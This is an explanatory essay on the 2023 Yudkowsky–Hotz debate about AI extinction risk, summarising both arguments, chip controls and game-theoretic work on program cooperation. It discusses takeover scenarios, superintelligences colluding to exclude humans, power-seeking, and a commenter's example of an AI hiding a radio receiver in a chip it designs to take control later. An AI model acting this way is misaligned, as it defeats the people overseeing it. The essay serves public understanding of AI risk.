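# The 2023 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and George Hotz on AI risk

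## The debate of 15 August 2023 and the ideas it assumed

On 15 August 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky and George Hotz debated for about ninety minutes, live on Twitter and YouTube, whether artificial intelligence is likely to wipe out humanity. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, moderated. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, thinks AI probably will wipe out humanity if anybody builds machines far smarter than people. Hotz, a hacker who later founded AI companies, disagrees. In a blog post the next day, he predicted that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable".

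For about twenty years, a fairly small circle of researchers and hobbyists had considered the idea that AI might end the human species. In 2023 the idea reached podcasts and the general press, and public debates about it came in quick succession. A few weeks before the Hotz debate, the writer Coleman Hughes put Yudkowsky on a panel with the AI critic Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson (2023) guessed that Hughes wanted people who agreed that AI could go catastrophically wrong but disagreed about nearly everything else.

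### The two men and the format

Yudkowsky, then 43, had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. He had also coined the term "friendly AI" for superhuman systems that reliably act on human values, and written a long Harry Potter fan novel about rationality. By 2023 he was calling for a halt to AI development. Patel had already interviewed him for four hours that year. By Patel's account, he kept looking for reasons AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky explained why each one failed. A listener who shared the interview in the forum post *Eliezer on the Lunar Society Podcast* called it part of "a real media blitz tour".

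Hotz was 33 and had become well known at 17 for working out how to unlock the original iPhone. He later reverse-engineered the PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him for it. In 2015 he started comma.ai, a self-driving car company, and by the time of the debate he was also running tiny corp, which develops tinygrad, a small software framework for neural networks. In between, he was briefly an "intern" at Twitter.

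Hotz was an unlikely choice to argue the optimistic side. USENIX's *George Hotz*, a speaker biography from about 2016, describes AI as "the last problem humanity will ever have to solve" and adds that he "thinks we have about 19 years left on this planet". At the end of June 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone. "Yes, but maybe for a different reason", he answered, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. His reason was that people would use AI to manipulate other people, or that humanity would amuse itself to death watching an endless stream of generated video. A few minutes later he partly withdrew this, saying that AI would destroy "everything we call society today" but that killing the whole species is extremely hard.

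Six weeks later, Hotz came to the debate to argue against a narrower claim, that AI could escape human control within ten years. Patel said at the start that he would "mostly stay out of the way" (automatic transcript in Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?*, 2023), and he largely did. Late in the debate he stepped in with his own questions, asking Hotz why his picture of the future would save anybody.

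The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took timestamped notes while he watched. His *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate* (Mowshowitz, 2023) describes Hotz as driving the discussion and raising challenges while Yudkowsky defended a fixed position. The ninety-minute debate is therefore organized around Hotz's doubts, and anyone who wants Yudkowsky's case in order has to assemble it from his replies.

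### The terms they used

Both men used a vocabulary that had grown up on forums like LessWrong, and they stopped to define very little of it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. A system that could learn chess, then accountancy, then how to run a laboratory would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not. Hotz had told Fridman that he did not much like the term, since "general intelligence is defined to be whatever humans have".

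A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far better than any human at every kind of thinking that matters. It would outperform people in science, engineering, persuasion and war by as much as Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, outperforms them at chess. In the debate, Hotz wanted to count corporations and governments as superintelligences because they do things no person can do alone. Yudkowsky refused because outsiders can often point out these organisations' mistakes, whereas by his standard people can no longer spot a superintelligence's errors.

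Alignment means giving an AI the goals that its makers or humanity intend it to have. If a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list, a misaligned system might turn patients away instead of treating them sooner, as the hospital intended.

The worry about alignment rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a strong chess engine, the engine will play to lose as skillfully as it once played to win. The thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but not that a clever machine will have bad ones. One reader who commented under Mowshowitz's notes had gone back to *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if objective moral facts exist, because an agent might be superb at achieving its ends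 and still be unable to grasp those facts. The reader granted that this was possible but thought it untypical, since a mind that learns about everything else would probably learn about morality too. This objection is compatible with the thesis, but disputes how much it tells us about the machines people are likely to build. Hotz accepted the thesis at the outset without raising this objection.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and each round of improvement helps with the next. For instance, an AI might find a better way to train AIs, and the resulting system might then find an even better way. "Foom" is the nickname for a very fast version of this process, in which an AI goes from about human level to far beyond it in days or weeks. A laboratory could have an AI as capable as its staff at the start of a month, and by the end of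 the month nobody there could follow what it was doing.

Hotz used the word "foom" more loosely. At the end he said he had come to argue against a foom of under ten years, but a nine-year climb would not be a foom in the ordinary sense. The question "how fast?" is ambiguous because it can refer to three different periods of time.

- Arrival time is when superintelligence first exists. Hotz's assertion in the debate that there would be none within ten years, so none before August 2033, is a claim about arrival.
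- Takeoff time is how long the climb from human level to superintelligence takes. If the first AGI came in 2030 and the first superintelligence in 2040, takeoff would have lasted ten years; in a foom it lasts weeks.
- Takeover time is how long a superintelligence then needs to overpower humanity. An AI that had to build its own mines, factories and robots first might need decades, and one that could do it with a few purchased laboratory orders might need much less.

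When superintelligence arrives, how long takeoff lasts, and how long it would then need to overpower people are separate questions, and a forecast about one is little help in answering the others. Superintelligence could arrive late and after a very short takeoff, for example, or arrive early and need a century to overpower anyone. In the debate, the speakers often moved from one question to another without saying so.

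### What both men accepted

According to Mowshowitz's notes, Hotz granted four minutes into the debate that recursive self-improvement is possible and accepted orthogonality. He later added that orthogonality also holds for humans. Another viewer, in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thought this point deserved more attention but could not see how it bore on the risk from AI.

Hotz also accepted that a large enough gap in intelligence would be fatal. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post transcribed the exchange, which begins at 15:08, word for word. Hotz suggested that if aliens showed up on Earth, humanity would be dead. Yudkowsky said it depended on the aliens, and that knowing nothing else he would give them "something like a five percent chance of being nice", but he agreed at once that they would have the power to kill everyone. Hotz replied that he had not expected this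 to be controversial, and said of intelligences "billions of times smarter than humanity" that "yeah, we're in trouble".

The concession is small because billions of times is a very large margin. Ten minutes earlier, Yudkowsky had asked Hotz how large a gap in capability and speed would be enough for doom. According to Mowshowitz, Hotz responded with a question about timing. The two agreed that some gap would be fatal, but Hotz never said how large it would have to be.

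Yudkowsky and Hotz were closer on a few other matters than the billing suggested. Neither expected AI progress to follow a strictly hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Hotz allowed that AIs might surpass humans at all tasks within ten years, and said that fifty would not surprise him either. He confirmed that "all tasks" included designing AIs and manipulating people. Both found the idea of an international centre controlling AI chips terrifying, but Yudkowsky still wanted one and said he would take whatever restrictions he could get.

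Hotz and Yudkowsky disagreed about foom. Hotz said several times that they had both dismissed it. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky replied each time that he still thought it might happen, but that his conclusion did not depend on it.

### The course of the conversation

The times below are hours and minutes into the video and come from Mowshowitz's notes, so they are approximate.

| From | Subject | What happened |
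|---|---|---|
| 0:04 | Opening claims | Hotz called it an extraordinary claim that an intelligence could run away inside a server farm and kill everyone with diamond nanobots (hypothetical machines on the scale of molecules), and Yudkowsky replied that a sufficient gap would do, however slowly it opened. |
| 0:06 | Timing | Hotz wanted a date, because a date tells people when to shut the machines down, while Yudkowsky held that the end point is much easier to foresee than the timing. |
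| 0:17 | Humans with computers | Hotz argued that a person with a computer is already far beyond a person without one, and Yudkowsky answered that no group of people, with any amount of practice, could beat Stockfish 15. |
| 0:28 | Conflict between AIs and humans | Hotz asked why machines would unite against humans when humans mostly fight one another, and the two went on to what an AI might want with the atoms in human bodies. |
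| 0:50 | The prisoner's dilemma | They disputed whether AIs could cooperate in a game where each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. |
| 1:02 | Nanobots | Hotz asked how exactly everybody would die and said that designing nanobots is a very hard search problem, and Yudkowsky kept asking him why. |
| 1:13 | Brain efficiency | They traded figures on how near the brain comes to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. |
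| 1:22 | Return to cooperation | Hotz called cooperation among superintelligences the plot of a science-fiction story, and Yudkowsky called it the point on which sufficiently capable minds converge. |
| 1:29 | Closing statements | Hotz foresaw AIs fighting AIs while humans went on fighting humans, and Yudkowsky repeated that he had not given up on foom. |

The actual conversation was less orderly. The question of timing came up again around 0:43, during the discussion of conflict, when Hotz argued that people would have time to solve alignment and Yudkowsky laughed at the idea. At 1:18 Patel returned to Hotz's earlier remark that AIs would build a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors around the sun) before bothering with humans, and asked why they would not kill him then. Hotz said that this would be slow and a problem for future generations. Mowshowitz thought the first half was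 better, and noted that Hotz had wandered into questions he had not had the chance to prepare for, particularly on cooperation.

### The surviving record

The video appears to be the only complete record of the debate. Patel published a transcript of his earlier interview with Yudkowsky, but apparently not of the debate. Viewers have transcribed little beyond Patel's opening words, the exchange about aliens, and a speech near the end in which Yudkowsky compares plans for playing superintelligences off against each other to designs for perpetual motion machines.

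Mowshowitz's notes are the fullest written account of the debate, and they lean towards Yudkowsky. He calls one of Yudkowsky's points correct in passing, and says he does not understand Hotz's closing vision at all. He also criticizes Yudkowsky: he thinks the claims about cooperation among superintelligences were hard for the audience to believe and that the case did not need them. Still, his account of what Hotz said is a quick paraphrase by an unsympathetic listener.

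Hotz's post of 16 August partly corrects for this. It briefly lists the points on which he still thought he was right, and it confirms that the prisoner's dilemma, nanobots and the efficiency of the brain were in dispute. It also shows where the notes may be wrong. Mowshowitz reports Hotz as saying that computers are close to the Landauer limit and that humans might be at it. Hotz wrote that the brain is "pretty close", but that current silicon is between ten and ten thousand times off. Either he misspoke during the debate and corrected himself afterwards, or the notes compressed two claims into one.

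Other viewers' accounts also differ. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* faults Yudkowsky for treating foom as though no one disagreed about it, whereas in Mowshowitz's notes Hotz keeps saying that the two agree and Yudkowsky keeps denying it. Nine days after the debate, Miessler (2023) set out both cases as numbered steps in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, but admitted that he was not too clear on what Hotz's argument was.

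The machine-made summaries are less reliable. Glasp's attributes to Hotz the view that humans will be able to align AI systems, but according to Mowshowitz's notes he thought alignment probably has no solution and was glad of it. It also describes both men as agreeing that talk of timelines is a distraction, which is nearly the opposite of what Hotz argued throughout the debate. ChatTube's *Debate*, another automatic summary, describes the stretch from 1:07 as largely about self-driving cars, while the notes place bioweapons and the brain's energy budget there. A paraphrase of Hotz is fairly safe where the notes and his own post agree, but a view reported only in the notes is a critic's account of what he said.

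## What Hotz and Yudkowsky each argued

Neither man laid out his full case during the debate. Hotz explained more of his in two other conversations from the summer of 2023, the interview with Fridman and a ninety-minute debate with Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture and shares Yudkowsky's fear that people will not survive superintelligence. Yudkowsky had been making his argument for years and gave parts of it in response to Hotz's questions.

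### Hotz's argument

At its strongest, Hotz's case goes like this.

1. AI capabilities grow exponentially but not explosively, so no system leaps from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks.
2. Many AIs of roughly similar strength will therefore exist at the same time, and they will compete with one another.
3. People will own AIs too, and will use them to defend themselves.
4. An AI that wants matter or energy can get it more cheaply from places where nobody fights back.
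5. So no AI, and no alliance of AIs, will be both able and willing to wipe humanity out. The future will be full of conflict, but people will be able to live in it.

Hotz could give up the claim that other matter is easier for an AI to get than the matter in people. According to Mowshowitz's notes, he said that an AI would go for Jupiter before it went for him, but he also allowed that the machines might come back for people once they had taken the other planets. Being a poor target therefore only gives humanity more time, which it hardly needs if people can defend themselves.

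Hotz's conclusion depends on competition. Leahy asked him to imagine that only the two of them had a powerful new way of training AI. Hotz protested that Leahy had "ruined my entire assumption", and agreed that they would then have a real problem. The pace of progress matters to him largely for the same reason. He told Leahy he could believe in a discovery that made AI ten times more efficient, which would leave the balance of power more or less intact, but not in one that made it a million times more efficient. If every competitor sped up together, Hotz could be wrong about the pace and still keep his conclusion. But his conclusion also requires them to keep competing, and Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligences would make deals with one another and leave people out.

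Hotz's argument also depends on people owning some of the AIs. Leahy accepted that there might be many superintelligences, fighting or working with one another, but expected them to ignore humans, much as people lost interest in horses once they had engines. Hotz replied that a thousand inconsistent AIs would pull society in every direction. If one political faction's AIs set out to turn everybody into paperclips (the stock example of a machine pursuing a pointless goal at everyone's expense), the other faction's AIs would oppose it. Leahy answered that the AIs could all be doing random things that had no place for humans. Leahy's argument is stronger, because competing AIs protect humans only if some of them act on humans' behalf, and Hotz's main reason for expecting that is ownership.

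Hotz told Leahy that an AI is aligned with you if you own the computer and run the software. Leahy challenged him to make LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta had released that year, impossible to trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he couldn't, but that this was a separate matter. He could build an AI that was on his side, but he couldn't stop a cleverer opponent from exploiting it. This distinction is fair, since a loyal AI can still be fooled. But Hotz also said that a weaker intelligence will never be able to stand up to a stronger one. If that is right, people are safe only while their own AIs are about as clever as anybody else's.

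### Open AI and concentrated power

Hotz's politics follow from this. He thinks the total amount of intelligence in the world will keep rising unless a war or similar catastrophe stops it, and that people can only influence who gets it. He told Leahy he was afraid of one person or a small group having a superintelligence when he did not, but not of living among superintelligences. He compared this to a chicken farm, where one man rules all the chickens, and he didn't want to be a chicken. The man's size doesn't explain his power, because farmers rule cows as well.

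On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hotz also argued that good people outnumber bad ones, as anyone who believes in democracy presumably thinks, so giving AI to everybody is certain to put more of it in good hands than in bad. A society that gives AI to only a few people may pick bad ones, and Hotz thinks it usually will, because the people who end up with power are rarely the ones anybody would want to have it. He expected personal AIs to filter out propaganda and scams the way ad blockers filter out ads, and said he would pay a great deal for one. He said "There's no way you end up paper clipped if everybody has an AI", and accused AI safety advocates of building the thing they feared, a single powerful model under central control.

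Greater numbers decide the outcome only if defence is about as easy as attack. Hotz admitted to Leahy that nobody knows whether this is true of AI, which could favour the defender, as encryption does, or the attacker, as nuclear bombs do. Leahy then described an extreme case, a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and that would destroy everything. Hotz said that everybody in such a world would die whatever they did. Leahy thought that people might still agree not to build the weapon, and that policy should focus on the scenarios in which they succeed. Hotz doubted that anything short of extreme tyranny could enforce such an agreement, and said he would rather die than live under it.

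Hotz judges whether a future is livable partly by how free people are in it. He told Fridman that he would always choose anarchy over tyranny, because under anarchy "you have a chance". Leahy asked why he didn't live in Somalia, then. Hotz compared himself to a tiger in a zoo, which would be more truly a tiger in the wild but finds it hard to turn down regular meals. He also thought he had a better chance of escaping if he stayed in America and used AI to help. He said that if he had an AGI in his closet, he would have it build him a spaceship and leave Earth at close to the speed of light.

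Hotz wanted AI companies to publish their designs and fundamental breakthroughs, but he did not insist that they publish their models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, since these are their product. He was angry with OpenAI for keeping even the size of GPT-4 secret and giving safety as the reason. He also had a commercial interest in openness, since his company, tiny corp, was taking orders for the tinybox, a $15,000 computer meant to run the largest open language models from an ordinary wall socket. He had started the company partly because he feared that Nvidia would become a monopoly and that a government would then take it over. He disliked renting computing power from the cloud because somebody else could shut it off.

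Hotz was less consistent about off switches in general. In June he told Fridman that nobody would be able to turn AI off. He argued that the head of Google could not shut down google.com and keep his job, and that the same commercial pressure would protect AI systems. In August he told Yudkowsky that the date of superintelligence matters because people need to know when to shut the machines down, but knowing the date would be of little use if nobody could do so.

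### The fear Hotz named instead

About 45 minutes into the debate, Hotz said his real worry about AI was that it would give people everything they had ever wanted. Mowshowitz notes that this left Yudkowsky briefly speechless.

The other two conversations help explain the worry. Hotz had in mind wireheading, which originally meant putting electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and now covers any life spent on artificial satisfaction. He reminded Fridman of the videotape in David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*, which is so entertaining that viewers would cut off a finger to see it again. He did not think a fixed tape could hold a person's attention for long, but he expected AI-generated video to do so. He reckoned that one humanity's worth of intelligence makes the videos people watch today, and said "you're done" once a hundred humanities' worth is making them.

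Hotz told Leahy that he considered mass wireheading worse than a war that killed everyone. Few people would agree with this ranking, but his position in the debate depends on it. It explains how he could hope that alignment has no solution and cheerfully predict endless fighting among machines. He thought an AI that did exactly what humanity wanted would be the most likely to destroy humanity.

This fear also complicates Hotz's own remedy, which is for everyone to own an AI that is loyal to them. Such an AI would supply the endless entertainment if its owner asked for it. Hotz told Fridman that he wanted AI friends himself and that his third company would sell AI girlfriends, adding "I mean it".

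### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's case also has five steps.

1. Training an AI to solve hard problems also gives it something that works like wants.
2. Nobody knows how to set those wants precisely in today's neural networks, so they will not include keeping people alive and free.
3. AIs are going to become far more capable than all of humanity put together.
4. If minds like these steer the future and none of them values people for their own sake, the future will have no people in it.
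5. Nobody will learn to set the wants in time, so everyone has to stop building more capable AIs.

Yudkowsky's argument does not need several of the ideas that Hotz attacked, so this list omits them. He repeatedly told Hotz that it does not depend on foom. It does not depend on nanotechnology either, although he expects a superintelligence to use it. He had also stopped talking about AIs that rewrite their own source code because, he said, audiences found the idea hard to believe and the argument no longer required it. He could also give up the claim that superintelligences would cooperate, if a war between them would be as deadly for bystanders as an alliance.

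Yudkowsky's argument does require that the difference in ability become very large and that an AI's wants be difficult to set. If engineers could reliably give an AI the wants they intended, there would be much less reason to stop AI development. Hotz suggested that slow progress would leave time to learn how. According to Mowshowitz's notes, Yudkowsky answered that progress would not be that slow, and that he had seen the people working on alignment and they were not going to solve it. Not everyone who shares his other premises shares that judgement. Leahy guessed that a group of very capable people could solve alignment in ten years.

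Hotz raised a different objection to stopping with Leahy. He said advocates of a pause talk as though the world were safe without AI, when thousands of nuclear weapons are already aimed at its cities. He compared them to critics of his driver-assistance devices, who object if a device causes one accident and forget the five that would have happened without it. A fair assessment would likewise weigh the harm AI prevents against the harm it causes. Accident rates for ordinary driving are known, but neither Hotz nor Leahy had a figure for how much AI would reduce the risk of nuclear war or how much danger it would add.

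### How training could produce wants

Yudkowsky argued, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that becoming able to solve problems tends to create a capacity for wanting things. Engineers train a neural network without writing a goal into it. They start with an enormous set of random weights, then repeat the same steps a vast number of times: they give the network a problem, score its answer, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score.

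Suppose a system is being trained to repair broken computer programs. If it tries one standard fix and then gives up, it will usually score badly. It will do better if it keeps pursuing a working program, notices when a step hasn't helped, and tries another approach. Training strengthens the weights that produce this behaviour. After enough training, the system steers towards certain results even around obstacles it has never met. Yudkowsky's argument only needs "wanting" to mean this kind of steering, and does not require the system to feel anything.

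Yudkowsky usually compares training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how many descendants they left, but it produced humans who want food, sex, company and status, and whose brains can design rockets, although no ancestor ever had to. Those wants led our ancestors to have descendants in their environment, but people with the same wants now use contraception. By analogy, engineers who train an AI to satisfy its users may get an AI with other wants that happened to lead it to satisfy users during training. The engineers would have trouble telling the difference, because they score the AI's behaviour and cannot yet work out what it wants from its weights.

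Hotz thought that evolution supported the opposite conclusion. He told Leahy that people crave power mainly because their ancestors had to compete for it, and that AIs will not have the same history. He told Yudkowsky something similar, adding that machines without this history would be worse at conflict. Leahy answered that an AI wouldn't need to crave power to seek it, because having more options would help with most of the things it might want. Hotz then conceded that a certain kind of powerful optimizer would seek power, but asked whether it would get any. He said that he was a powerful optimizer who sought power himself, and that people thwarted him at every turn. This reply returned to competition, which his argument depends on.

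Hotz's own expectations about how AGI would be built make Yudkowsky's first step harder for him to reject. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that training a model to predict text would never produce AGI, even by the time of a GPT-12, and that AGI would probably take reinforcement learning "in fancy environments". Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what its actions achieve, so the argument about wants is most persuasive for systems trained this way. Hotz seems to have partly shared this concern. He told Leahy that language models did not scare him because they learn from human writing, but that he would be more frightened of something as good as GPT-4 that had learned like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself.

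A forum commenter who followed the debate suggested keeping AIs from developing wants by giving them narrow jobs. A superintelligence that runs a chip company needs to know the whole situation, but one that only designs a chip needs just its training data, the specification and the results of earlier attempts, not what the chip is for. Another commenter replied that if he were the superintelligence, he would hide a radio receiver in the chip and take control of it later. This reply assumes that the system already wants something beyond the requested design. Yudkowsky's first step depends on whether training on narrow tasks produces such wants, and his analogy with evolution does not settle this, because evolution shaped creatures for a whole life.

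### The perpetual-motion comparison

Towards the end of the debate, Yudkowsky compared plans for controlling superintelligences to designs for perpetual-motion machines. An inventor adds gears until the machine is so complicated that he can no longer see why it won't work. A physicist can tell that the machine will stop without finding the faulty gear, because every part obeys the conservation of energy and so any combination of parts does too.

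Yudkowsky takes the same view of plans to play superintelligences off against one another, however elaborate the rivalries and alliances. He may not be able to say at which point a plan would fail, but he thinks the outcome is simple. None of the superintelligences wants a good future for people, "and so it doesn't happen", according to a viewer's transcript.

Yudkowsky compared perpetual motion to the hope of getting a good future out of parts that do not want one. Some viewers thought he meant that alignment itself is impossible, but according to Mowshowitz, when Hotz raised the possibility that alignment has no solution, Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could certainly solve it.

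The comparison is weaker than the physics because energy is conserved exactly, however anyone arranges the gears, while people often get things from a system that nobody in it set out to provide. Leahy gave an example in his debate with Hotz, although he was arguing for the more pessimistic side. He said capitalism has produced air conditioning and video games as happy side effects.

Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that shoppers get air conditioners because they have money that manufacturers want, and that they would get very little if they had nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. His speech does describe the humans as "not that smart" and unable to shape the machines' goals. But his argument then depends on the gap in ability, and someone who doubts that the gap will be so large has no reason to accept the comparison.

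### Control of AI chips

Yudkowsky wanted an international authority to control the chips used for AI, though he agreed with Hotz that the idea was terrifying. When Hotz said that exponential growth had mostly been good for people, Yudkowsky replied, according to Mowshowitz's notes, that weapons, viruses and computer chips must not get out of hand, but that growth in nearly everything else was great.

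Chips are the obvious thing to control because inspectors can find and count them. Anyone can copy a program or an idea in seconds, but training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialized chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, which use a lot of electricity. An authority could register the chips, confine large numbers of them to known sites, and check how their owners were using them.

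It would also have to deal with countries that refused. Yudkowsky had written in *TIME* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He later joined a panel with the futurists Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's report on the panel, *An extropian festival*, describes his proposal as a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it set off a conventional war. The opposing idea on the panel was a "technological immune system" of many separate defences, such as vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. This is close to the AI firewalls that Hotz favours.

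The *TIME* article was still causing arguments after an attack on the property of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. John Alioto, an AI engineer, blamed violent rhetoric like Yudkowsky's for helping to create the atmosphere in which the attack happened. The podcaster Liron Shapira completely disagreed in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* They differed over whether the passage had incited violence or had only explained how any strictly enforced treaty has to work. Yudkowsky was writing about what states should do under an agreement, not encouraging individuals to attack anyone. But Hotz objected to what states would do. He told Leahy that he agreed with Yudkowsky about everything up to bombing the data centres.

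Hotz was open to some limits on computing power. Leahy had proposed a temporary cap on the computation anyone could use to train a model. Hotz said he more or less agreed with the idea but thought the proposed numbers were far too low. He would start to worry when somebody could repeat, within 24 hours, all the computation human brains had done in the history of civilization. Instead of a fixed cap, he suggested limiting each organization's share of the world's computing power to less than 51 per cent, and perhaps to 20 per cent. He took the first figure from cryptocurrency, where anyone who controls most of a network's computing power can rewrite its records.

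The two kinds of limit guard against different disasters. A limit on shares keeps any one group from dominating, but it lets the total grow forever, so five companies that each had a fifth of the world's chips could all build superintelligences that nobody can control. Leahy pointed out that equal shares of hardware would also not mean equal power, because some developers have much better software than others. A fixed cap like the one Yudkowsky wants would restrict everyone, but whoever inspected the chips and enforced the cap would have the kind of power Hotz fears most.

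In June, Hotz had told Fridman that he could respect the view that nobody should have powerful AI, which is Yudkowsky's position, but not the view that only trusted authorities should. Putting Yudkowsky's position into practice would require an authority, though, and Hotz did not believe that authority would refrain from using the technology itself. He thought Yudkowsky's whole circle overlooked this problem. By his own account, he moved to Berkeley in 2014, walked into MIRI's office and announced that he was there to join the cult, and came away convinced that its members understood practical politics poorly.

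People much closer to Yudkowsky have raised a version of the same objection. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* introduces a four-hour conversation between him and Mark Miller, a senior fellow at Foresight who shares many of his long-term goals. Miller argues that a ban would make it more likely that a single superintelligence dominates everything, which he regards as the greatest danger. Yudkowsky still favours the treaty. If he is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, Miller's objection loses most of its force, because it makes little difference whether one or twenty escape.

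### What they have said since

Yudkowsky still makes the same argument. He set it out most fully for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 and written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. The "it" is a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods. The book explains that engineers grow AIs instead of designing them piece by piece, and that an AI may not end up wanting what its makers trained it to do. People, for example, evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. The book also describes how an AI might defeat humanity, but presents this as one possibility among many, just as Yudkowsky in 2023 refused to let his case depend on nanobots.

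The book is more specific about policy than Yudkowsky was in the debate, where he said he would accept whatever restrictions he could get. It calls for an international ban and suggests that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. A single tinybox, with six much weaker graphics cards, would be below that limit.

During the debate, Hotz called cooperation between superintelligences the whole crux. In a blog post on 16 August 2023, he proposed what he thought was a deeper crux, though he said he was "totally" spitballing. The question was whether AIs will look like formal systems, whose behaviour other programs can prove things about, or like "inscrutable weight matrices". He expected them to remain inscrutable for ever and was glad, because he thought this would prevent them from cooperating safely with one another.

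Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can read the weights of today's networks, but he sees this as a danger because it means nobody can make sure that an AI wants people to survive. Hotz's optimism requires AIs to remain opaque, to superintelligences as much as to people. In the debate, Yudkowsky denied that they would. He expected sufficiently capable AIs to rebuild themselves in some other form, which might still be inscrutable to people but need not be to the AIs themselves.

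## Whether superintelligences could cooperate with one another

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to settle their conflicts by agreement, because a war would waste things that all of them want. Suppose two AIs claim the same resources, worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war over them, but the war would destroy 20 units. Each AI can expect 40 units from fighting and 50 from an equal split. Any two minds that see this have a reason to look for a deal, and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would be smart enough to find one that lasts.

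Hotz doubted that any deal would last, because once the AIs had agreed to the split, each could do better still by attacking while the other was off its guard. Near the end of the debate, he asserted that AIs cannot prove to one another that they will cooperate, so everything would keep betraying everything else forever. According to *Summary of and Thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky Debate*, he thought this was great. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would have the intelligence and a strong motive to find a solution.

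Mowshowitz points out that Yudkowsky did not mention the existing work on this problem. Yudkowsky himself had begun working with five others in 2013 to design programs that can cooperate after reading one another's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) sets out the results. Hotz knew of the paper, but wrote the day after the debate that he was still "99% sure this is impossible" for complex systems in the real world.

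### The prisoner's dilemma

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their payoffs, with Player 1's first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the two AIs, cooperating might mean keeping a truce, and defecting might mean a surprise attack. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets nothing by cooperating and 1 point by defecting. Defecting therefore gets Player 1 an extra point whatever Player 2 does, and it lowers Player 2's score by two. Player 2 can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better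 by changing only their own choice.

Hotz thought the table made the answer obvious, and most game theorists would agree with him about the ordinary game. The payoffs already include everything the players care about, such as their reputations, so pointing out that a good player would feel guilty doesn't change the answer.

Some people have argued that rational players should cooperate anyway, an idea that Barasz and colleagues trace to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if they both cooperate. This is not much help to rival AIs, which may have very different designs and no reason to assume that they think alike. But an AI wouldn't need that assumption if it could predict what its opponent would do.

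### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 2 points each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 point at best. Neither gains by switching, so two programs can cooperate in equilibrium even though they play only once and nobody punishes defection afterwards.

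This works only between exact copies. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that the two programs would defect if one had a harmless comment added to its code, or if one were written in Python and the other in C++. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each will be simulating the other simulating it, and neither will finish.

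### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues solved this by having the programs prove things about each other. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Any program can be coded as a number, so these axioms also allow proofs about what programs do.

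No opponent can exploit FairBot. If an opponent is going to defect, there is no valid proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates this proof and explicitly states its assumption that the axioms never lead to a false conclusion.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This may seem surprising, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either predicted defection or gave a bad argument for cooperation.

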